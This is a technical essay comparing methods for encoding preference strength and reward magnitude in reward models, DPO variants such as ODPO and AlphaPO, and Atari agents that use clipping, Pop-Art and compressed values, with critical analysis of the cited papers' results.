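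For that top grade, the likelihood loss simplifies to −log σ(g − 3), which is Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 3. For lower grades too, the margin loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gives this grade *or a higher one*, with the margin as the threshold. *Beyond Binary Preferences* therefore goes too far in calling margins ad hoc, since a margin fits the threshold model if "better" means "at least better". The margin loss leaves out the upper limit, which is the information that the judge could have chosen "much better" and didn't.

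The paper's other loss, the all-threshold loss, scores the gap g against each threshold separately. It adds −log σ(g − t) for every threshold t that the gap should exceed and −log σ(t − g) for every threshold it should stay below. A gap far from its proper interval is on the wrong side of several thresholds and is penalized for each. Under this loss, the target gap for "better" is about 2.6, because five thresholds push the gap up and one pushes it down. As printed, the formula gives a tie and "slightly better" the same penalties, apparently because of an indexing error.

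Both losses learn the thresholds together with the rewards. If every training pair already falls in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps every pair in place and lowers the loss, because the noise becomes smaller by comparison. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite rewards and thresholds minimize it. Adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds fixes this. In one experiment, the thresholds kept growing throughout training without the penalty, but both the thresholds and the rewards settled with it.

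### The typo and the ruined egg

The typo example shows how differently the methods use the same labels. Suppose 99% of judges call A slightly better than its misspelt copy, and the other 1% call the copy slightly better. Suppose also that 90% call A much better than the twenty-minute answer, and the other 10% call that answer much better. The table gives the best-fitting gap for each pair, assuming the network can fit the two pairs separately.

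| Method | Gap for the typo | Gap for the ruined egg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loss | 4.60 | 2.20 |
| Scaled loss, multipliers 1 and 3 | 4.60 | 2.20 |
| Margin loss, margins 1 and 3 | 5.59 | 5.08 |
| Soft labels, 0.75 and 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.82 |
| Likelihood loss, thresholds as above | 0.98 | 5.08 |

The multiplier changes nothing here, because it strengthens the votes on both sides of a pair equally. But if the 10% who prefer the twenty-minute answer called it only slightly better, the gap for the ruined egg would rise to 3.30. The multiplier also matters when one network cannot fit every pair exactly, because pairs with strong labels then count for more.

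The margin adds nearly its full value to each gap, but that isn't enough to put the faults in the right order. If judges instead call A only "negligibly better" than its misspelt copy, the typo gets a margin of 0. With the larger of Llama 2's two sets of margins, the typo's gap is 4.60 and the egg's is 5.08, so the ruined egg correctly counts as worse. With the smaller set, the egg's gap is only 3.10, so the typo counts as worse again. The choice between two equally reasonable sets of margins therefore determines which fault the policy is penalised more for.

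Under both soft labels and thresholds, the ruined egg correctly counts as worse than the typo, because both methods can keep the reward gap between two answers small. It counts as less than twice as bad under soft labels and about five times as bad under these thresholds.

### How principled is the threshold model?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* derives its likelihood loss from a model of the judge and estimates the threshold for "better" from the data instead of having the developer set it. The paper presents this method as a principled replacement for hand-chosen margins, multipliers and soft labels, but the model of the judge rests on several assumptions that the labels do not establish.

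The model keeps the logistic curve, although according to the paper a Gaussian one would also work. The choice of curve matters most for the top grade, where the gap has no upper limit. The model also assumes equal noise on every pair. The typo example violates this assumption, because judges would agree on "slightly better" far more often than the model allows. When the noise has its standard scale, an interval one unit wide can receive at most 24% of the labels. The likelihood loss still gives a sensible gap in this case, but only because the middle of the interval is the best fit the model can achieve.

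Every judge must also use the same thresholds on every prompt. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, which the paper uses, the raw labels had an agreement score of only 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, discarding pairs on which even these differed widely, and leaving out pairs with an average near zero. They then rounded the average of the three labels for each pair to a whole number. A rounded average is less noisy than one judge's opinion, and the thresholds describe these averages rather than any individual judge.

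Labelling instructions can also give different kinds of faults the same grade. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference instructions, annotators choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, and also when there are major differences in readability and formatting. Learning the threshold for "much better" can't show which of these differences matters more.

Developers must choose λ, because the method does not learn it from the data. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. This choice also helps set the scale of the rewards, though adjusting β can compensate for that.

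### Accuracy and predicted strength

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares six methods using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two training datasets and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench), giving twelve results per method. RM-Bench tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to the influence of style. The "symmetric" version of the likelihood loss forces the thresholds for B to mirror those for A, while the "asymmetric" version learns all six thresholds separately.

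| Method | Average accuracy over the twelve results | Times best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin loss | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 68.0% | 1 |
| Likelihood, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version does best overall, but the asymmetric version does worse than both the multiplier and the margin. The two versions share the same theory and differ by only three learned numbers, yet the asymmetric one scores 3.5 points lower. This suggests that the details of training matter at least as much as whether the loss has a statistical derivation. Each result comes from a single random seed.

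The paper claims a larger advantage in the severity of errors. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 3.83. The symmetric model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50. Making fewer errors is a real improvement, but the smaller gap is hard to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds also shrinks the reward scale. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would make the average gap ten times smaller without correcting any errors.

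Predicting the grade is a more direct test of whether a model has learned preference strength. On validation data from HelpSteer3, a dataset with the same seven labels, the symmetric model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

Always guessing a tie would come within one level about 55% of the time on the HelpSteer2 data, because 22% of pairs are ties and another 33% have a slight preference one way or the other. The symmetric model clearly beats that on HelpSteer2, but the rival methods, which fit thresholds to reward models already trained with the older losses, do not. The best of them came within one level only 48.7% of the time.

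The paper concludes that thresholds have to be learned together with the rewards. However, the researchers fitted the later thresholds to gaps on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. Networks often produce larger gaps on pairs they were trained on, so these thresholds may be too wide for new pairs. Fitting them on fresh pairs would have been a fairer test.

A final experiment randomly moved every training label up or down one level, within the limits of the scale. RewardBench accuracy barely changed, from 84.3% with the original labels to 84.6%. The random shifts largely cancel out across many pairs, so a model can still learn typical preference strengths. But the result suggests the exact level of any one label contributes little to ranking accuracy.

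### Giving each answer a rating

Another approach predicts a rating for each answer instead of a label for each pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* draws a random score for each answer, and the answer with the higher score wins. In practice, the scores are ratings from 1 to 9, and their probabilities are the ones the language model already gives to those digits as its next output. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer wins, and the reward is the average rating under these probabilities.

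The loss and the reward can rank two answers differently. Suppose the preferred answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 1, while the rejected answer is certain to get a 6. The preferred answer gets the higher rating in 60% of draws, but its average rating is only 4.6, so it gets the lower reward. Taking the average also assumes that the nine ratings are equally spaced, an assumption the threshold model was designed to avoid.

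The basic loss uses only votes, and it pushes preferred answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1 however slight the preference. In an extension, annotators also mark each answer as good, normal or bad, and the loss pushes its rating towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. On a test of role-playing dialogue, a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on a mixture of role-play and general data picked the preferred answer 73.8% of the time. Adding margins raised this to 75.3%. The basic rating model scored 74.4% and the extended one 75.8%. Information about quality improved both kinds of model, and the two ways of using it gave similar accuracy.

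### Margins without graded labels

Some developers use a model to set the margin. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases it on the reward model's confidence, to avoid the cost of human grading. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's text-prediction loss on the rejected answer minus its loss on the preferred one. If the model predicts the preferred answer better, training requires a larger gap between the two answers' rewards. If it predicts the rejected answer better, the margin is negative and this requirement is weaker, which may limit the damage from mistaken labels.

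In role-playing tests, the plain Bradley-Terry model agreed with human judgements of character knowledge 56.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 65.0% with the margin added, and to 68.6% when the model was also trained to keep predicting text well. These are large gains over a baseline not far above chance. But the margin measures how predictable the text is to the model, not how strongly anyone prefers an answer. As written, the margin formula also adds up the loss over every word, so a rejected answer gets a larger margin just for being long.

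Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, return to human judgement but avoid grades. They propose showing a labeller two preferences, A over B and C over D, and asking which is stronger. The model's current gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(g(stronger) − g(weaker))

Training treats g(weaker) as fixed when computing the update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. This method doesn't require assigning numbers to grades or using shared thresholds, though it still uses the logistic curve. The researchers also had to cap the margin to keep training stable, so they still had to choose one number by hand.

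The experiments used DPO on a dataset where AI judges had scored every answer, so the stronger preferences could be identified from the scores. One version compared each preference with two weaker ones, and another paired preferences at random, which made strong preferences appear more often. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer in new pairs, and how often a separate reward model scored its policy's answers above plain DPO's.

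| Method | Picks the preferred answer | Win rate against plain DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Multiplier from the scores | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Inferred margin, two weaker preferences each | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Inferred margin, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The most accurate method produced only the third-best policy. Chittepu and colleagues found that it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones, which increased the total number of correct rankings because weak preferences are common. The multiplier had beaten the margin on RewardBench in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments. Here it was negligibly more accurate, but the margin produced a much better policy.

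## Why take the logarithm of a gap between two scores?

When answers come with scores, a developer who wants a margin has to decide how large it should be for each score gap. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed a rule for DPO that usually takes the logarithm of the gap. Their theory gives a reason to subtract some margin, which they call an offset, but doesn't determine its size. The direct evidence for the logarithm is one experiment on a small model.

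As in the IPO loss, h measures how far training has moved the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, so βh is the gap between DPO's implied rewards. DPO with an offset (ODPO) changes the plain loss, −log σ(βh), to

−log σ(βh − Δ), where Δ = α × f(score gap)

Here f is any increasing function and α sets how strongly the offset applies. Amini and colleagues mostly set α to 1 and f to the natural logarithm.

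### What the Gumbel argument supports

The derivation of the ODPO loss adds the Gumbel noise that underlies the Bradley-Terry model to the two implied rewards. The preferred answer's noisy reward then exceeds the other's by more than Δ with probability σ(βh − Δ), which gives the loss.

This calculation is correct for every number Δ, so it supports using the raw gap or its square just as well as using the logarithm. It also treats a scored pair as a report that the noisy gap exceeded Δ. This "at least this much better" reading also fits Llama 2's margins.

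The raw gap has a stronger theoretical justification than its logarithm when the scores are the rewards that the developer wants to maximise, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty then has βh equal to the raw gap. ODPO would push βh past that value, since its loss keeps falling as h grows, but a squared error like IPO's could use the raw gap as its target. Logged gaps can't generally serve as targets, because the reward gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If A scores 3 points above B and B scores 3 above C, both logged gaps are 1.10, but the logged gap from A to C is 1.79 instead of 2.20.

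### What the logarithm does

Write s for the score gap. With a logged offset, the ODPO loss simplifies to

log(1 + s^α × exp(−βh))

and its push on βh is s^α / (s^α + exp(βh)). With α at 1, the push at the start of training, when h is 0, is s/(s + 1). A pair with nearly equal scores therefore gets almost no push. A raw offset would give that pair a push of about a half, the same as plain DPO.

Once the policy strongly favours the preferred answer, the push is roughly s × exp(−βh). At the same h, a pair with a gap of 6 then gets six times the push of a pair with a gap of 1, compared with 148 times if the offsets were the raw gaps. The logarithm makes an offset behave much like a multiplier on pairs the policy already gets right, but the push still can't exceed 1 on pairs the policy gets badly wrong.

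The offset depends on the units of the scores. A gap of 1 gives an offset of 0, which is plain DPO, and a smaller gap gives a negative offset. A negative offset makes the pair count for less than it would in plain DPO, but doesn't reverse the preference. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the offset as non-negative, which the logarithm does not guarantee.

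Multiplying every score by c adds α log c to every offset. The table shows this for ratings on a seven-point scale with α = 1, before and after dividing the ratings by 6.

| Gap in points | Offset | Initial push | Offset after dividing by 6 | Initial push after dividing by 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.79 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
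| 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | −0.41 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.83 | −0.18 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ratings contain the same information in both cases, but a six-point gap initially gets 1.7 times the push of a one-point gap on the original scale and 3.5 times on the smaller scale. Adjusting α can't undo this change, because α multiplies the logarithm, while changing the units adds a constant to it. If the offset were α times the raw gap, dividing α by c would undo the change exactly. A developer could make the choice of scale explicit by writing the offset as α log(s/s₀), where s₀ is the gap that should get an offset of zero, as in plain DPO.

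β matters too. For βh to exceed the offset, training has to multiply the odds by more than s^(α/β). For a gap of 6 with α at 1, that factor is 36 when β is 0.5 and about 60 million when β is 0.1.

Standardising the gaps is one way to remove the units. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes α-DPO as subtracting the mean gap and dividing by the standard deviation. α-DPO standardises the policy's own implied gaps, so the offset doesn't reflect a judge's view of how much better an answer is. *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets its margin according to how much of the data should fall within it, but the best setting still differed between datasets. A 99.9% setting made a model repeat itself when trained on data with small reward gaps, while a 95% setting weakened performance on data with large gaps.

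### What the experiments found

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with plain DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the scores. They tried 14 values of β and looked for results on the Pareto front, meaning no other result had both more positive reviews and a lower KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all of the results on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500.

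The second task was to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO largely caught up, and ODPO's share of the Pareto front fell to 57%.

The third task was to summarise Reddit posts, with offsets based on human ratings from 1 to 7. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's choices are. It preferred ODPO's summaries 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is clearly above half.

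The test of the logarithm used only the movie reviews and 5,000 pairs. All three forms of the offset did better than plain DPO. With the logarithm of the gap, the average probability of a positive review reached about 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 0.4. With the raw gap, it reached 0.8 at a divergence of about 1. Results with the difference between the logarithms of the two scores were in between.

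The way the sentiment scores were calculated may explain why. A review classified as negative scored 1 minus the classifier's confidence, and one classified as positive scored 1 plus that confidence, so every score fell either between 0 and 0.5 or between 1.5 and 2. The table gives the three offsets for some possible pairs.

| Scores | Log of the gap | Gap of the logs | Raw gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
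| 1.95 and 0.05 | 0.64 | 3.66 | 1.90 |
| 1.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| 1.95 and 1.55 | −0.92 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | −0.92 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.95 and 1.94 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The logged gap never exceeds 0.69 here, and it is negative whenever both reviews have the same sentiment. Training almost ignores the last pair, whose scores are nearly tied. Under the other two forms, training pushes every pair at least as hard as plain DPO does. The lower KL divergence could therefore come from smaller offsets or from ignoring near-ties, rather than from the logarithm's shape. Amini and colleagues varied α only for the logged gap, from 0 to 1, and found that larger values brought higher rewards and more divergence. A fairer test would have varied α for the raw gap as well.

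Later work hasn't settled the matter, partly because some of it drops the logarithm. *AMaPO* (2025) presents ODPO's offset as the raw reward difference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) includes ODPO as a baseline but sets its offset to 0.75 times a preference grade from 1 to 3, so its results for this version of ODPO are not evidence about taking the logarithm of a gap.

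### Allowing for noisier prompts

Khorasani and colleagues' own method addresses the assumption that judging noise is the same on every prompt. They give each prompt a noise scale q, so the probability of preferring A to B becomes σ((r(A) − r(B))/q). For a pair with grade k, they then consider two losses:

−log σ(βh/q − k) and −log σ((βh − k)/q)

In the first loss, the margin is in units of noise, so for a pair with a grade of 3 and a q of 2, βh must exceed 6 before the term inside the sigmoid turns positive. In the second, the margin is in units of reward, so the threshold stays at 3 and a large q only makes the loss less sensitive near it. The noise model is compatible with both losses, so the units of the grades are another choice to make.

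Votes alone can't separate q from the reward gap. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins can separate them, but only if a prompt has several comparisons whose margins don't add up like differences between fixed rewards. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data meet that condition, and 22,112 have just one pair of answers. So they train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure βh − k on the prompts each policy hasn't seen. They then train a small network to predict q from the prompt, with q limited to between 1/2 and 2. They acknowledge that this q may reflect the auxiliary policies' errors as well as noise in human judgement.

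Their best version also divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length in tokens, the words or word pieces a model generates. The table shows how often a reward model scored each method's answers higher than plain DPO's, for policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SimPO is a DPO variant that uses the average log-probability per token and one fixed margin.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 further prompts |
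| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Graded margins and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Graded margins and length division | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| All three | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% |

The learned scale adds only about one point without length division and about nine points with it on the larger set. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the version without length division took its scales from a 1-billion-parameter model. All the policies used a single training seed. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the full method won 57.7% of the time against the version without the learned scale.

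### Inferring strength from the votes alone

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, try to recover preference strength without grades or scores. For a pair with reward gap g, their loss is

−τ log σ(g/τ) + ρτ

where training picks the best τ for each pair within fixed limits, and ρ is a constant. In theory, if a share p of judges prefer one answer, the best gap is τ times the log-odds of p. Pairs with enough disagreement get the smallest τ, and the rest get the largest.

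With limits of 0.1 and 5 and ρ at −0.5, the switch happens at about 80% agreement, where the target gap jumps from 0.14 to 6.9. A 90% vote gives a gap of 11 and a 99% vote gives 23, so the typo still counts as about twice as bad as the ruined egg, and the method exaggerates the difference between weak and strong agreement.

The scale for each pair, τ, also adds no new information. The best τ depends only on the pair's current gap and on constants shared by all pairs, so the method in effect replaces the usual loss with a different function of the gap. With the settings above, the push to widen the gap stays near 0.2 as the gap grows from 0.14 to 6.9, so large gaps can keep growing. Under the usual loss, the push falls from 0.47 to 0.001 over the same range.

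This curve helped in simulated robot control. Averaged over ten seeds, the best policies' returns rose from 2,724 to 2,875 on one task, from 2,918 to 3,177 on another and from 1,325 to 1,692 on a third, although the reward models predicted preferences about equally well with and without it. Hong and colleagues also built a DPO version and used it to train Llama-2 7B to summarise posts. The learned gap was 30.4 for a pair in which the rejected summary degenerated into repetition, compared with 1.13 under plain DPO, and 0.031 for two very similar summaries, compared with 0.385. The learned scales also tended to be larger where labellers had reported more confidence, which suggests that the model's own gaps carry some information about preference strength.

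### Weighting and filtering pairs

A developer can also use score gaps to decide how much each pair should count. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) multiplies a pair's loss by a coefficient based on the reward difference. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train an initial model on all the data, rank the pairs by the absolute reward gap it assigns, and train again on only the pairs with the largest gaps.

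In Lin and colleagues' DPO experiment with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 rated the policy's answers above the dataset's preferred answers 73.6% of the time after training on the top 60% of pairs, compared with 66.8% after training on all the data and 62.2% for the best random subset. They chose the 60% cut-off after comparing several, which probably inflates the result somewhat.

The justification for the filter is that the loss from a single vote is closer to the loss expected over many votes when a pair has a large gap. But the derivation averages the vote shares and the reward gaps separately, as if they were independent, even though the gap determines the vote share in the Bradley-Terry model. Without that separate averaging, the difference between the two losses is (1 − p) × g for a pair with gap g and vote share p. This is zero for an exact tie and largest at a gap of about 1.3, so the argument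 doesn't show that the closest pairs are the most harmful.

Label errors seem a better explanation. When GPT-4 re-judged a sample of the training pairs, it agreed with the original label for 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps and for less than half in the fifth with the smallest. Filtering would then help mainly by removing nearly random labels, and that benefit doesn't require a gap of 6 to count for more than a gap of 3.

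Other experiments fit this explanation. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports poor results from pairs with small reward gaps, but also finds that pairing the best answer with the worst, which gives the widest gap, usually works less well than pairing answers about two standard deviations above and below the mean reward. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) removed all pairs with a gap below 5, and the choice among the remaining pairs then mattered little. Picking the pairs with the largest gaps gave an average score of 61.0, compared with 60.8 for random pairs and 60.0 for those with the smallest gaps.

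*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps pairs with a small gap between DPO's implied rewards, because a small gap there means that the model still has something to learn from the pair. This is compatible with keeping pairs that have a large gap between a judge's scores, since the same pair can meet both conditions.

### Changing DPO's own logarithm

DPO also contains a logarithm of its own, in the implied reward β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Unlike ODPO's, this one follows from a stated assumption, because it comes from measuring change by KL divergence. Other measures of change lead to other curves. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, apply one such family to SimPO. If p is an answer's average probability per token (the geometric mean), SimPO's reward is β log p, and AlphaPO's is

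β × (1 − p^(−α)) / α

This α is unrelated to ODPO's. As it approaches 0, the formula becomes SimPO's logarithm, and at −1 the reward is linear in p. With β at 1, the logarithm adds 0.69 to the reward whether p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8. With α at 0.25, the first rise adds 1.13 and the second adds 0.80, so doubling p adds more to the reward when p is small.

The aim is to control a side effect of preference training, which often lowers the probability of the preferred answer while lowering that of the rejected one even faster. Probability then moves to answers outside the training pair, which may be worse. Gupta and colleagues found that a slightly positive α reduced this effect and gave the best results. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers with a reference model's and adjusts for length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 45.4% of the time after AlphaPO, 42.1% after SimPO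 and 39.2% after DPO. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, AlphaPO's lead over SimPO was smaller, at 53.0% to 51.7%. Because they tuned α for each model and SimPO is the special case α = 0, the extra setting alone would tend to produce some gain.

The benefit may not extend to DPO itself. Gupta and colleagues report that f-DPO, an earlier method that used the same family of curves but did not divide by length, performed best with the ordinary logarithm.

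## What did game-playing agents learn when their rewards were clipped or compressed?

Video games provide numerical scores, so developers don't have to infer the size of the differences between rewards from votes or grades. They have often discarded or compressed those differences anyway, because neural networks train badly on numbers of very different sizes. Some of these transforms change what the agent is trying to achieve, while others change only the units of the network's predictions, which the agent converts back to points whenever it adds up rewards.

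Researchers usually test game-playing agents on a set of several dozen Atari games. Many agents learn to predict the value of each action, meaning the expected total of discounted future rewards, and then take the action with the highest value. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size, with γ slightly below 1.

### Clipping the rewards

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained the deep Q-network (DQN) on many Atari games with the same training settings. Because scores vary enormously between games, they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes the effect on Ms. Pac-Man, where it lists a pellet as worth 25 points and a ghost as worth 100 to 1,600. After clipping, each counts as 1, so the agent maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it gets.

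Clipping rewards is harmless in Pong, where no reward is larger than 1, but not in bowling. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) consider a bowling game with a single throw. Under clipped rewards, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. Clipping therefore loses even ordinal information, because hitting one pin earns the same reward as hitting ten.

### Rescaling instead of clipping

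Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can stop a network from learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tried this on a simple catching game, and a standard algorithm's score fell from 0.99 to 0.002. This is partly because doubling the size of the training targets quadruples the updates to a network's lower layers, as van Hasselt and colleagues work out.

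Their remedy, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on

(target − μ)/σ

The agent recovers the value in points as σ × output + μ. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that every prediction in points stays the same. Pop-Art only shifts and stretches the values, so the goal is still the game's score. In the catching game, it restored the score to 0.996 when rewards were 1,000 times larger. When they were 1,000 times smaller, the agent played almost at random with or without Pop-Art.

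van Hasselt and colleagues compared a clipped agent with an unclipped Pop-Art agent on 57 games. These are some of the scores.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
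| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent was indifferent between ghosts and pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead, so the Pop-Art agent was maximising near-term points rather than the final score.

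That explanation doesn't cover Star Gunner, where the Pop-Art agent did worse than random play. It also did worse than random in Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command. An agent that had learned to pursue points even over a few seconds should beat random button presses, so the Pop-Art agent probably failed to learn in all three games.

The Pop-Art agent, which learned from unclipped rewards, did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. Its median advantage was only 0.4 percentage points on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, though its mean advantage was 34 points. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that the typical gain was small because clipping, which counts rewards regardless of size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

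*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) separates the two effects more clearly by training one agent to play all 57 games with and without each technique.

| Median score, as a share of human play | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without Pop-Art | Just under 60% | Near 0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Agents without Pop-Art learn only when rewards are clipped. Clipping adds only nine points when Pop-Art is used, so most of clipping's benefit seems to have been numerical. Pop-Art also helps when rewards are clipped, because the totals still vary with how often each game gives a reward.

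### Compressing totals

A curve can shrink large numbers more than small ones and still be reversible. Pohlen and colleagues use a square root:

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

Its inverse is

h⁻¹(y) = sign(y) × (((√(1 + 0.04 × (|y| + 1.01)) − 1) / 0.02)² − 1)

The small term 0.01x keeps the inverse from becoming too steep. van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, use a logarithm:

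f(x) = c × ln(x + γ^k) + d, with inverse f⁻¹(y) = exp((y − d)/c) − γ^k

The constant γ^k sets roughly the smallest value that the network can represent accurately. The Atari experiments used a c of 0.5, a γ of 0.96 and a k of 100, which makes γ^k about 0.017. For positive rewards, they used a d that maps a value of 1 to 0.

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give it a logarithm that also accepts negative numbers:

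symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), with inverse symexp(y) = sign(y) × (exp(|y|) − 1)

| Transform | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root | 0.42 | 10.05 | 199.0 |
| Logarithmic mapping | 0 | 2.29 | 4.60 |
| Symlog | 0.69 | 4.62 | 9.21 |

The result depends on whether symlog is applied to each reward or to the total. Suppose one route through a game gives a hundred rewards of 1 point and another gives a single reward of 150, and ignore discounting. Applying symlog to each reward makes the first route worth 69.3 and the second 5.0, so the agent takes the route with fewer points. Applying it to the totals gives 4.6 and 5.0, so the 150-point route still ranks higher.

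Pohlen and colleagues apply their curve to totals. The network stores h(value), and the training target for an action is

h(r + γ × h⁻¹(stored value of the best next action))

The agent converts its prediction for the next step back into points, discounts it, adds the new reward in points, and compresses the sum again with a function h. If nothing in the game is random, the stored values converge to h of the true values for any strictly increasing h. Inverting h then recovers the true values exactly, and compression doesn't change which action is best.

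van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, also study curves that the agent never inverts. One of them replaces the usual discounted value γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1. If one action leads to a sure value of 1 and another has a 1% chance of leading to 200, the second is worth twice as much on average. With γ at 0.5, this curve makes the first worth 0.41 and the second 0.13. The agent has become risk-averse, which may be useful but is a different goal.

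### What randomness does

Random outcomes can make an agent risk-averse even when it reverses the compression. A network trained with a squared error learns the average of its compressed targets, and converting that average back into points gives less than the true average.

Suppose one action gives a sure 20 points and another gives an even chance of 0 or 100. The table shows the value an agent would find for each action if it averaged the compressed outcomes and converted the result back to points.

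| What the network averages | Sure 20 | Even chance of 0 or 100 | Preferred action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 20 | 50 | The gamble |
| Square root | 20 | 31.6 | The gamble |
| Symlog | 20 | 9.0 | The sure 20 |
| Logarithmic mapping | 20 | 1.3 | The sure 20 |

The logarithmic mapping is the harshest because it maps 0 to −2.05, almost as far below zero as it maps 100 above zero. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error depends on the action, since some actions are riskier than others. The error would do no harm if it were equal for every action.

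Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may settle on the wrong values in random environments. Their proof that it settles at all in such environments covers only γ below about 0.02, and they use 0.999. Their experiments probably didn't test this weakness much, because Atari games are deterministic by design. Their agent, which also learned from human demonstrations, beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. On six games chosen for closer study, the agent did significantly worse when the square root was removed or replaced with Pop-Art. They suggest that the demonstrations may have put Pop-Art at a disadvantage by supplying large rewards before its running statistics had adapted.

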